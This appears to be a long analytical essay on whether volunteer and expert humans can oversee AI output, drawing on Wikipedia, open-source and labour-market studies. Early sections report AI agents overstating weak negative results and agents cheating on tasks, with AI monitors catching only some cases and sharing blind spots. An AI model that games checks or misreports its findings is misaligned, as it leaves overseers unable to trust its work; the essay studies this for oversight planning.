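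The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. But they tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

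AI reviewers had already raised many of the experts' objections. In its review of the paper that Nguyen graded, the agent noted that six hand-designed statistics couldn't support such a broad conclusion. But it listed this flaw alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. The experts knew which objection was fatal to the paper. AI-drafted critiques may therefore save experts time without making their expertise less necessary.

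It's also unclear how reliable the AI reviewers' verdicts are. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but one outside tool did so for early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. Grading took days of work by people who had already spent months on the same questions, so the study covers only two papers. Newer models may write better papers with fewer obvious failures, but experts would then have to look harder for the failures that remained.

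### When the checker misses what the producer missed

An AI checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the AI that did the work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents' errors are likely to coincide more than those of separate human researchers, because the agents often share weights, training data and training methods. They add that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the rest, and that some AI errors may look so unlike human errors that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for them. They base this on how developers build the systems and don't measure the size of the effect.

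Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 pieces of work, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. An AI checker catches 90 percent of errors and never rejects sound work. A second AI checker then reviews the work the first one approved. In the second row of the table, half of the errors fall in a blind spot that the producer and both checkers share.

| | Errors left after one checker | Errors left after two | Error rate in approved work |
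|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 100 | 10 | 0.1 percent |
| Half the errors in a shared blind spot | 550 | 505 | 5.3 percent |

If the two checkers share a blind spot, the second removes only 45 of the remaining 550 errors. A buyer who assumed the checkers were independent would expect about one bad piece in 900 approved ones, but the true figure is about one in 19. Adding a third or a hundredth checker of the same kind would make the buyer more confident without catching any of the 500 errors in the shared blind spot.

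*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in pure mathematics and Codex, another OpenAI product, reviewed it. OSVerify, a different AI tool, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro fixed it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times and found no errors, but OSVerify found a second one that invalidated the proof. The OpenAI tools may have shared a blind spot, or they may just have been weak reviewers. Either way, the case suggests that using varied checkers can help.

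Different AI models may offer only limited variety. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and the pattern held across models. Proofs that rely on the same steps could fail at the same steps, but the comparison measures structural similarity, not shared errors. To fill in the table with real numbers, researchers would need to know how often a checker misses an error that another model made.

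Some checks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues were more vulnerable than others because they relied on an AI model's judgement. The agents and the monitors that read their code were all Claude Opus 4.8. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, but that count would miss any cheating the model can't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also used the operating system to keep the unseen test data out of the agents' reach, which doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. Lean's kernel has the same advantage because it applies fixed rules, so an invalid step can't get through by seeming persuasive.

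People can expose a shared blind spot by sampling approved work. In the example with two checkers, an expert who examined 60 randomly chosen approved pieces would have a 96 percent chance of encountering at least one error. She would have to recognise it without help from the tools that had missed it. If she had learned her field mainly by asking those tools, she might share their blind spot.

### Which kinds of "enough" tools can provide

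AI tools help most with coverage, the share of output that gets checked. When people can state in advance what correct work looks like, as with a theorem or a good test, a few experts can write and check the specification while machines check any amount of output against it. Full coverage still takes more experts as output grows if correct work can't be specified in advance, as in the research that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

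Covering many fields takes many people, even if each field needs only a few. Buzzard could pick out the notable results in number theory, but Lean wouldn't equip him to do the same in quantum computing. If a country had 200 fields where AI errors could do serious harm and each needed 20 experts, it would need 4,000 experts, however good their tools were. Finding 20 enthusiasts seems achievable in number theory, but less clearly so in drainage regulation.

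The biggest risk of relying on a small group is the loss of independent checks. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports. However good the five may be as judges, no outsider can check their verdict until they release the proof. Tools could spread the power to check proofs or concentrate it. Anyone with a computer can run Lean on a published proof without asking the company that produced it. An AI reviewer supplied by that company gives outsiders much less independence, and they would need enough experts of their own to notice its mistakes.

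## Interest and enjoyment: how many people they reach and which work they favour

Interest can supply overseers only if enough people in enough fields have it and it makes them want to check work as well as produce it.

### Whether checking AI is enjoyable

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people enjoy an activity for its own sake when it satisfies three needs: autonomy (feeling that they chose the activity), competence (feeling that they are good at it or getting better) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). The theory gives some idea of what volunteers would find rewarding or tedious about AI oversight, though it wasn't developed with that work in mind.

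Volunteers can usually work on whatever they like, which makes random sampling difficult. If they skip the dull outputs, nobody learns how often the AI system gets those wrong. Volunteers could keep some of their autonomy by choosing their field and hours while a computer randomly selects the outputs they review.

A sense of competence is harder to supply, because a checker of good AI work rarely finds errors. In the staffing example, a volunteer who gives two and a half hours a week does five half-hour checks. If one output in 1,000 contains a serious error, she will come across one about every four years, and if she misses it, she may never find out. She therefore gets little evidence that she is good at the task, and even less as the AI improves.

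Overseers could get more feedback if someone planted known errors in the work they check. If one output in 20 contained a planted error, the same volunteer would see one about every four weeks and could find out whether she had caught it. These outputs would take up 5 percent of her checks. Some evidence suggests that people will work carefully for feedback. On the website LabintheWild, volunteers take part in experiments and receive personalised results. *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (2024), a study of how pictures help people learn from Wikipedia, recruited some participants there and cites earlier findings that these volunteers pay more attention, answer more consistently and score higher than participants on paid platforms. But people go to LabintheWild to test themselves, so the difference may come from who signs up.

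An overseer also gets less human contact from correcting a machine than from correcting a junior colleague, who might thank her and do better next time, but she can still get it from other overseers. Evidence from Wikipedia suggests that such contact matters. The researcher Jana Gallus tested awards for new editors and attributed the awards' effect mainly to a feeling of belonging, according to Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* Only about 6 percent of the recipients displayed the award on their own pages.

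### What economists did when asked to check Wikipedia

Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024), in *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, tested whether experts would check Wikipedia articles in their own fields. In 2016 they emailed 3,974 academic economists, each with at least five papers in a public archive, and asked them, without offering a fee, to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on a few articles.

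The researchers sent six versions of the email, which their 2020 draft describes. All six said that an average Wikipedia article received 426 views a month, and half added that the recommended articles had each received at least 1,000. Two versions didn't mention citations, two said the articles might cite the economist's own research, and two said this and also promised to acknowledge her contribution on a page used by Wikipedia's economics editors.

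Chen, Farzan and colleagues found that 45 percent of the economists were willing to help in the baseline condition, and 51 percent when the email suggested an article matched their expertise. The University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* reports that promising more readers or public acknowledgement did not affect the response rate.

The increase to 51 percent may not have been real, because in the draft it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The reason for any increase is also unclear. The email signalled a good match by mentioning the economist's own publications, so she may have said yes because the topic interested her or because she liked being cited. The draft treats the citation as a private benefit, while the published article treats it as a signal of a match.

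None of the six versions had a significant effect on what the economists contributed. Of the 1,603 who said yes, 512 (about a third) commented on at least one article, or 13 percent of everyone contacted. Counting the willing economists as overseers would have overestimated the supply threefold, even though the researchers had made the task about as easy as they could. The economists typed into a box beside the article and didn't have to learn how to edit Wikipedia.

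Thirteen percent is still impressive for an email from strangers, but the economists gave little time. If all 512 spent the full 20 minutes, they supplied about 170 hours, less than 1 percent of the 25,000 hours that the staffing example needs every week. If one expert in eight agreed to work two and a half hours a week, a country would have to approach about 80,000 experts to recruit 10,000. A smaller share would probably agree to a weekly commitment than to a single 20-minute request.

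What did predict better contributions was how closely the article matched the economist's research. To measure this, the researchers compared the words in the article with those in the abstracts of her papers. Better matches produced longer and better comments. Their model of an expert's decision suggests why:

net benefit = value to readers + private benefit + value of her remaining time − (effort ÷ match quality)

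Match quality can be at most 1, a perfect match. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the same comment takes an expert twice as much effort. A specialist in game theory can correct an article on coordination games from memory, but she'd have to read up on business cycles before correcting an article about them. The University of Michigan summary adds that experts probably enjoy reading about their own areas, care more about whether the public gets an accurate account of them, and take pleasure in feeling competent.

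Good matching is therefore an inexpensive way to get more work from a country's existing volunteers, but it conflicts with random sampling. The draft cites an earlier experiment in which a program suggested articles for Wikipedia editors to improve. Suggestions similar to the editors' previous work led to nearly four times as many edits as random ones. If random assignment reduced checking as sharply, 10,000 volunteers would supply 6,250 hours a week instead of 25,000. Sampling at random within each expert's specialty would avoid much of this loss, but only in specialties that have volunteers.

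### Making and inspecting

It seems plausible that people would rather make something than inspect what someone else has made. Someone who reads an encyclopedia article and finds no errors has no finished work to point to afterwards, unlike the person who wrote it.

To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign experts to be asked either to write or to check. The economists' experiment asked only for checking, so it shows that many experts will agree to inspect something in their field, but not whether more would have agreed to write. In an unpublished experiment that the draft mentions, two of the same researchers emailed 9,532 psychologists asking them to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2 percent agreed, a far smaller share than among the economists. The researchers think naming the economists' specialty in the email's subject line may have helped, but the experiments also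 differed in other ways.

A case at Xerox suggests that the chance to create something doesn't always lead people to contribute to a shared resource either. Xerox ran a system for its service engineers to share repair tips. Many engineers downloaded tips, but only an estimated 20 percent had ever submitted one that passed validation. They were employees, so the case is weak evidence about hobbyists.

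The researchers posted 1,097 of the economists' comments on the discussion pages of the relevant articles. Three years later, volunteer editors had incorporated 114 of them, or about 10 percent. Better comments were more likely to get in, so some of the rest may not have been worth using. But someone still had to read each comment, decide whether it was right and rewrite the article. Oversight includes correcting errors, and interest in a subject may lead an expert to point out an error without leading anyone to fix it.

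The evidence for a general preference for making things is therefore thin. There is stronger evidence that experts' willingness depends on the particular task, including how well it fits what they know. This is mildly encouraging for AI oversight, since organisers can change how they assign checks more easily than they can change what experts generally prefer.

### How many volunteers there are, and how much the busiest do

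Wikipedia is the obvious example of large-scale unpaid knowledge work. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports more than 600,000 active users across all languages. Over the past decade, Wikipedia's pages averaged about 508 million views a day, or roughly 850 per active user.

English Wikipedia has about 270,000 active users. If they were all experts who checked AI for two and a half hours a week, they could do the work in the staffing example 60 times over. But Wikipedia counts registered users as active if they have made one edit in the past 30 days, even if they only corrected a comma. Most people who try editing don't keep it up. Active users make up less than 2 percent of the more than 15 million registered users who have edited English Wikipedia at some point.

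Citizen science, in which members of the public help with research, can also attract people to small tasks. *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* drew 445 volunteers and 303 paid participants. Each article and its questions took about two minutes, judging by what the paid participants earned. Recruiting many people for tasks this short does not replace finding a few who will spend years learning a field.

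Some of those who stay do far more work than others. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 volunteers in the staffing example do half of the 25,000 weekly hours. Those 1,000 people give 12.5 hours a week each, and the other 9,000 give about 1.4. Losing 100 of the busiest removes 1,250 hours a week, as much as losing 900 of the rest. The table shows what happens if the work is spread more or less evenly.

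| Volunteers who do half the work | Hours a week for each of them | Hours a week for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half of all volunteers) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| 500 (a twentieth) | 25 | 1.3 |
| 100 (a hundredth) | 125 | 1.3 |

The last row is impossible because nobody can volunteer 125 hours a week. If 1% of the volunteers did half the work, at no more than 15 hours a week each, the country would need about 83,000 volunteers to reach 25,000 hours. So a recruiter who multiplied the number of volunteers by an enthusiast's hours would badly overestimate the supply.

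Time spent keeping up with the rules makes checking depend even more on the busiest volunteers. If everyone needs half an hour a week to keep up, someone who gives 12.5 hours has 12 left for checking, while someone who gives 1.4 has 0.9. The busiest tenth would then do 60 percent of the checking. They would also be the most likely to leave at the same time, since they are more likely to know each other and to care about the same disputes.

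After the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, dismissed some workers, volunteer editors discussed a strike in solidarity with the staff union, and more than 1,000 signed a pledge. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, described them as a sizable part of the most active editors and warned that a strike could halt updates. If so, well under 1 percent of active users would have the power to stop Wikipedia's updates. But the newsletter doesn't measure how much work the signatories did, and some might not stop editing, since giving up a hobby is harder than signing a pledge.

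Volunteers are also spread unevenly across subjects. Seets and colleagues report that the most revised article on English Wikipedia, with more than 59,000 revisions, is a list of staff at WWE, a professional wrestling company. Lists of current mixed martial arts fighters and Netflix programmes also rank high. These lists need constant updating, so their edit counts don't measure enthusiasm alone. But some people will evidently keep a list of wrestlers current without pay, and a country can't count on finding volunteers to do the same for pension rules.

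Some language editions of Wikipedia already have more articles than the available people can check. The edition in Cebuano, a language spoken in the southern Philippines, has about 6 million articles, more than any other except English, but relatively few active users. The linguist Sverker Johansson built a program that generates articles in Cebuano and Swedish, which let one enthusiast add articles without adding anyone who could read them critically.

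### The volunteers who remove AI text

Wikipedia now has a community devoted to something close to AI oversight. Around December 2023, a few editors on a chat server noticed that many articles shared the same odd phrases. They founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove AI-generated material that breaks the site's rules. By February 2026 it had more than 200 registered volunteers, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. They can get results because a rule allows the immediate deletion of articles clearly generated by AI.

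Two hundred is about one in 1,350 of the active editors on English Wikipedia. That understates the effort, since editors can remove AI text without joining the project. But the workload is large. Ellia Lebleu, one of the founders, says the detection company Pangram flagged about 20 percent of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 or 16 percent in early 2026. She calls these figures a very conservative lower bound. She says in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* that the decrease could be due to new rules or to AI text that is harder to detect.

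Much of this clean-up doesn't require expertise in the article's subject. In 2023 a volunteer could recognise ChatGPT's writing by phrases such as "stands as a testament", whatever the article was about. Another sign is an editor posting five long articles within five minutes. These signs are good reasons to suspect that a machine wrote the text, but they don't show whether the text is accurate, and a careful AI system could write an accurate article in the same style.

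The remaining errors increasingly resemble those that only experts catch. Lebleu says invented references have become much rarer because AI models can now find real sources, but citations that don't support the text are "extremely commonplace". An editor in the project has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but Lebleu warns that it won't always be right.

AI-generated text can also get into an encyclopedia through its sources. The French technology publication Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia then found more than 30,000 references and footnotes citing 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). If a volunteer needed ten minutes to check and replace each one, the job would take about 5,000 hours. Two hundred people giving two and a half hours a week would finish it in ten weeks,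 provided nobody added more.

AI tools can add to editors' work even when people use them in good faith. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites earlier research that found such tools make complex tasks easier but leave editors responsible for evaluating, verifying and adapting the results.

Wikipedia's communities have responded partly by refusing the work. In February 2026, German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-generated text, with exceptions for checked translations and corrections of spelling and grammar. In March, English Wikipedia banned using AI to generate or rewrite articles, but still allows it for copy-editing and translation (Semafor, *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*, 2026). A ban makes sense for an encyclopedia whose volunteers can write the articles themselves, but a hospital or welfare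 office that depended on AI for most of its expert work couldn't protect its overseers this way.

AI Cleanup is good evidence that people will volunteer to inspect AI work, and that a few hundred of them can organise, develop methods and influence policy. It is much weaker evidence that volunteers could supply expert judgement on everything AI produces. Its volunteers are also defending something they helped to build, which makes their task easier to care about than most.

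### Whether enthusiasts can become a large and capable community

An optimist could reply that today's small communities are a poor guide to what interest can achieve. Wikipedia began in 2001 with no articles and now has over 66 million in 342 languages. Enthusiasts can also attract experts. Chen, Farzan and colleagues' draft cites research finding that Wikipedia's medical articles improved substantially in accuracy and coverage as more medical professionals and researchers contributed.

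But AI might take away the audience that makes the hobby worthwhile. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent from the year before, which it attributed to generative AI and AI search summaries. In March 2026 it said the drop in readers was affecting the number of new accounts and contributions. An earlier loss of readers came when the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia. One study found that editors outside the country, who could still use the site, then contributed 42.8 percent less. The economists didn't respond to the promise of more readers, but they were choosing between modest audiences and weren't at risk of losing one.

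Chess is the best-known example of a game that people kept playing after machines surpassed them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Programs on an ordinary phone now play better than any human, yet millions of people still play, and many use those programs to improve. This is evidence against the view that people will stop mastering a skill once a machine is better at it.

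Chess also has advantages that most expert work lacks. A game ends within hours and has a clear result. Players can see from their ratings whether they are improving, and they can always find an opponent of about the same strength. In the terms of self-determination theory, chess amply satisfies the needs for competence and relatedness. The best players can also earn prize money and teaching fees, so even in chess, interest need not be the only motive.

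Playing chess well is different from overseeing a chess program. A strong player can often explain why the program's move is good, and she can sometimes find a mistake. For example, programs have sometimes rated a position as winning when a good player could see that it was a "fortress", in which the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent can't break through. But when a grandmaster and a modern program disagree, the program is usually more likely to be right. Programs have improved so much that the grandmaster's skill, though she has kept it, is less useful for correcting them.

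Researchers could measure how much oversight chess players can provide by showing them moves recommended by a strong program, secretly replacing some with slightly worse ones, and counting how many replacements the players notice without a computer. A rating earned against other people wouldn't be enough to show this, because human opponents make mistakes that are easier to exploit. The same test would be useful in law or engineering, where keen amateurs might produce skilled work but be unable to spot the mistakes of a more skilled person or AI.

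## How far unpaid expertise depends on paid careers

The 512 economists who commented on Wikipedia articles were not paid for it. But each already had at least five papers in a public archive when the email request arrived, and people mostly learn to write economics papers to get and keep a university post. If universities stopped hiring economists, there might be far fewer people qualified to comment a generation later.

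Other unpaid experts also tend to have paid jobs. Many open-source maintainers work for companies, and most peer reviewers earn a salary from a university or research institute. Current volunteering is therefore not direct evidence of how many people would volunteer if expertise stopped paying. That number depends on how much of volunteers' skill, spare time and motivation comes from paid work.

### Unpaid programming as a signal to employers

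Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would give their work away. They doubted that altruism could explain it, since many of the beneficiaries were large companies and there was no obvious reason for programmers to be more altruistic than people in other industries. They assumed instead that a programmer joins a project only if she gains from it overall:

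net benefit = immediate benefit − immediate cost + delayed benefit

A programmer's immediate benefits include any wage and the use of the improved program. The main drawback is the time she spends, which matters less if she enjoys the work. Later, she may get a better job, money from investors or the respect of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group these delayed benefits as the "signaling incentive", because she gets all of them by showing her talent to people who can reward it. The hope of a job is a market motive and the hope of respect is a status motive, but the same code can serve both, so it's hard to tell from her behaviour which matters more.

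Economic theory predicts that programmers have a stronger incentive to signal their talent when the right people can see their performance, when effort greatly affects it, and when it reveals a lot about their talent. Open-source projects meet these conditions well. Anyone can read the code, see who wrote it and judge how hard the problem was, whereas a company usually keeps its code secret.

The theory also suggests which tasks volunteers will neglect. Lerner and Tirole expected writing documentation, helping users and designing easy interfaces to be weak signals of a programmer's skill, because the people who benefit can't judge it. Supporters of the programming language Perl planned an institute to make sure someone did the less glamorous jobs, but the plan failed, perhaps because of the personalities involved. Some AI-checking tasks would probably signal skill much better than others.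 A reviewer can show her talent publicly by exposing a famous system's embarrassing mistake, but not by carefully approving 200 sound benefit decisions.

Programmers who want an audience also join the projects they expect other programmers to join. A project can therefore thrive or fail because of expectations alone. Lerner and Tirole compare this to academic fads, in which researchers neglect some fields for years even though those fields are no less interesting than the popular ones. Volunteer overseers who wanted recognition could neglect whole fields in the same way.

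Paid work also gave programmers the problems they solved. Lerner and Tirole studied three successful programs, and all three began with difficulties in somebody's daily work. Brian Behlendorf, who helped start the Apache web server, ran the server for *Wired* magazine's website. Larry Wall created Perl while programming for the computer manufacturer Burroughs, where he had to produce reports from two computers for a government project. Eric Allman wrote the email program Sendmail after struggling with incompatible networks as a graduate student who also helped run Berkeley's computers. Companies such as IBM later hired many Apache contributors, and many newcomers to the project joined it as part of their jobs.

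Three successful projects can't show how many contributors would have stayed if employers had lost interest. Lerner and Tirole may also have dismissed enjoyment too quickly as an explanation, which puzzled them because a programmer could presumably have the same fun in a commercial team and get paid for it. But if the commercial teams disappeared, unpaid projects might be the only place left to enjoy programming with others. Some people who now program for a living would then do it as a hobby, though they would have learned to program while it was still paid work.

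### Living for an activity and living off it

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished between living "for" politics, which means finding purpose in it, and living "off" it, which means depending on it for income. Many people do both. Weber argued that to live for politics without living off it, a person needs income from elsewhere that doesn't take all her time to earn. A landowner who collects rents can spend the week in parliament, but a factory worker can't. He concluded that if political work is unpaid, the wealthy will do most of it.

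A person may love welfare law and be willing to study it for life, but she still has to pay her rent. Some scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries didn't need to earn a living, and their work shows how much people can achieve out of interest when money isn't an obstacle. Henry Cavendish, a grandson of two dukes, identified hydrogen as a distinct substance and measured the density of the Earth with remarkable accuracy. Charles Darwin never held a paid scientific post. His father paid for his voyage on the *Beagle* and supported him afterwards, and Darwin later spent eight years classifying barnacles. Someone with similar means could presumably study pension rules for as long, provided that he found them interesting.

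But independence had a drawback. Cavendish had no career to advance, and he left much of his research on electricity unpublished. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published it in 1879, nearly 70 years after Cavendish died, and by then others had rediscovered some of the results. AI overseers would likewise be of little use if they found errors but didn't report them.

Equally gifted people without a fortune needed an income. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, could do research because the Royal Institution in London hired him as an assistant in 1813. Alfred Russel Wallace, who developed the theory of natural selection independently of Darwin, paid for his travels by selling the specimens he collected. He had money troubles for much of his life, until the government granted him a pension in 1881.

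Many people who could become experts may lack the means to do it unpaid. Suppose, for illustration, that in a country of 20 million, one person in 1,000 has the talent and interest to master a science, and one in 100 can live without working. If wealth and talent are unrelated, 20,000 people could become experts, but only 200 of them could afford to do it unpaid. A pessimist could cite that gap, but an optimist could reply that if AI made the country rich enough to give everyone an income, all 20,000 could work unpaid, as Darwin did.

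### What people do with more money or more time

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on what people do with an unearned income. The trial studied low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, whatever they did, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments raised household income by about 40 percent.

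People who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and the share with a job was 3.9 percentage points lower. Time diaries they kept on a phone app showed that leisure increased more than any other kind of activity. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on self-improvement. Volunteering would come under the app's "community engagement" category, which the researchers don't report as having grown.

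The education results are a little more encouraging for younger people. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary from the organisation behind the study, reports that younger recipients worked 1.8 hours a week less and that the effects on formal education were larger in this group. However, in the 2025 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on degrees, and the increase in schooling among people in their twenties was not significant either. Economists they had asked for forecasts expected enrolment to rise by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, but the estimate for the final year was 0.2 points.

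Even if the recipients had spent all of the 1.4 hours a week learning a field, they would have practised for about 73 hours a year and needed 27 years to match one year of full-time work. But $1,000 a month for three years doesn't make anyone independent in Weber's sense. Most recipients still needed a job, more than half had children, and all of them knew that the payments would stop. The trial gives no sign that modest financial security turns people into experts, but it can't show what recipients would do with a lifelong income and 40 free hours a week.

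Mass unemployment gives people far more free time, though in worse circumstances. *Unemployment and Digital Public Goods Contribution* (Kummer, Slivko and Zhang, 2020) examined whether people wrote more for Wikipedia after the 2008 financial crisis. It ranked Germany's 402 districts by how much unemployment had risen and compared the top 30 percent with the bottom 30 percent in the six months before and after January 2009. Unemployment rose by 1.86 percentage points in the hardest-hit districts and by 0.33 points in the least affected.

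Anonymous edits rose by about 6 percent in the hardest-hit districts relative to the others, and the amount of text anonymous users added rose by about 10 percent. The effect was strongest in the first four months and had faded by the fifth. Kummer and colleagues found no increase among registered users, who do most of the editing. German Wikipedia as a whole received fewer contributions after the crisis began, so the extra edits only slowed a decline.

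Kummer and colleagues found larger effects when they compared 20 European countries over two years. In the countries that the crisis hit hardest, the number of people making 5 to 100 edits a month rose by 14 percent relative to the other countries, and the number making more than 100 rose by 13 percent. In Italy, the 14 percent rise would mean about 340 more editors while about 300,000 more people were unemployed, or roughly one extra editor for every 900 additional unemployed people. The researchers can't tell whether the new editors were unemployed, and an edit needn't involve any expertise.

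People in the hardest-hit countries also read Wikipedia more, and Kummer and colleagues think this led many of them to edit it. Someone who loses a job today may ask a chatbot instead and never see an article that needs correcting.

When Americans lost working hours, only 2 percent of that time went to civic and religious activities, according to a time-diary study cited by Kummer and colleagues. For someone who had worked 40 hours a week, that is 48 minutes a week. If displaced experts spent all of that time checking AI, the country in the staffing example would need about 31,000 of them to supply its 25,000 hours a week. Experts who miss their work may well give more time than the average unemployed person, especially if they have enough to live on, but neither study looked at experts separately.

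### What happens to experience when practice falls

A displaced expert has already learned her field. Newcomers need to practise, and so do experts who want to stay good. Catalini and colleagues represent this with an equation for a society's stock of experience:

yearly change in experience = working practice + simulated practice − decay rate × experience

Working practice is time that people spend doing the kind of work AI can take over. Simulated practice is time they spend on realistic exercises. The stock stops changing when practice exactly replaces what people lose through forgetting, retirement and changes in the field:

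steady-state experience = (working practice + simulated practice) ÷ decay rate

Suppose that people supply 100 units of working practice a year and no simulated practice, and that 10 percent of experience decays each year. The steady state is 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 units. Then AI takes over most of the work, and working practice falls by 80 percent to 20 units. The new steady state is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 units. The decline is gradual, and after *t* years the stock is:

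experience = 200 + 800 × e^(−0.1*t*)

The last column of the table shows what a check would cost relative to its starting cost. Under the cost-to-verify formula, halving experience doubles the cost if wages and feedback delays don't change.

| Years after practice falls | Experience | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 685 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 494 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 308 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 240 | 4.2 |
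| Eventually | 200 | 5.0 |

The decay rate is a guess, but it affects only how fast experience is lost. At 10 percent a year, half of the eventual loss occurs within about seven years, and at 5 percent it takes about 14. At either rate, an 80 percent fall in practice eventually causes an 80 percent fall in experience unless something replaces the lost practice.

Simulated practice could replace practice on the job. Keeping all 1,000 units would take 80 units of simulated practice a year, and keeping 500 would take 30. In a fuller version of the model, an hour of simulation counts in proportion to its realism, so people would need twice as many hours if the simulators were half as good as real work. Catalini and colleagues say people would go from learning while earning to paying to practise, and somebody would have to fund the simulators.

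Hobbyists could also replace some of the lost practice. Suppose a person used to practise for 40 hours a week at work and now gets eight. If she adds two and a half hours in her free time, she practises 26 percent as much as before, and in the long run she keeps about that share of her experience. If she adds 12.5 hours, like the busiest volunteers in the earlier example, she keeps about half. But she would have to do the work herself, because in the model, time spent checking AI's work adds nothing to experience. This is probably too strict, since a checker learns something when she finds out whether she was right, but it fits Bainbridge's concern that operators who only monitor a machine lose their skill.

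The fuller version also includes formal education, which multiplies the value of practice:

new experience = constant × education^γ × practice^(1−γ)

Here γ measures the importance of theory in the field, from 0 to 1. Catalini and colleagues suggest that it is high in theoretical physics and low in entrepreneurship, but they don't estimate it. If γ is 0.8, an 80 percent fall in practice reduces experience by only 28 percent in the long run. If it is 0.2, experience falls by 72 percent. Unpaid expertise should therefore survive best in fields that people can learn largely from books. In a field such as dam safety, where much of the skill comes from working on real dams, an enthusiast who learned only from books would lack most of what she needs.

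### The juniors whom firms no longer hire

There is some evidence that young people are already getting less working practice. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary by a university professor, describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 16 percent in relative terms since generative AI became widely available, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

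Brookings also cites Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who examined data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Firms that adopted generative AI hired far fewer juniors than other firms did, but they mostly didn't dismiss the juniors they had, and they kept about as many senior staff. This is what to expect if firms keep using the expertise they have without training replacements.

The decline is still much smaller than the 80 percent in the worked case. If working practice fell by 16 percent and stayed there, experience would eventually fall by the same amount. The true loss of practice could be greater, because juniors who still have jobs may leave the difficult parts to AI. An employer can't tell from the results, since a memo a junior wrote with AI may look the same as one she worked out herself. The loss could also be smaller if people who would once have joined these firms are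 learning the same skills elsewhere.

A newcomer also has to consider how long a career in checking AI would last. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which every correction an expert makes becomes training data that helps AI do her job. Experts as a group might be better off withholding their corrections, but each has a reason to sell hers, because someone else will supply the data if she refuses. An expert near retirement may not mind, but a twenty-year-old might decide that ten years of training isn't worth it, even if checkers are well paid today.

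Optimists think AI can teach people faster than junior jobs did. The Brookings commentary accepts that a patient AI tutor is possible, but its author sees students asking for solutions instead of hints. But those students need grades, and many are preparing for a job. Someone who studies a field only because it interests her has less reason to skip the difficult parts. If mastery stopped paying, fewer people might study, but those who did might use AI more as a tutor and less as a shortcut.

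### More volunteer hours and fewer new experts

The loss of paid work could increase volunteering while reducing the number of experts. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts who each stay active for 40 years, so 25 leave and 25 join every year. Each volunteers two and a half hours a week, for a weekly total of 2,500 hours. Now suppose the paid work disappears, the remaining experts double their volunteering to five hours a week, and only five newcomers join each year.

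| Years after paid work disappears | Experts | Volunteer hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 20 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 25 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,000 |

Total volunteer hours would stay above their original level for 25 years, although the number of experts would fall from the start. By the time the hours dropped below that level, half of the experts would have gone, and training replacements would take years. The table also leaves out the checking that these experts used to do for pay. Losing that work could reduce total oversight immediately, even as volunteering doubled.

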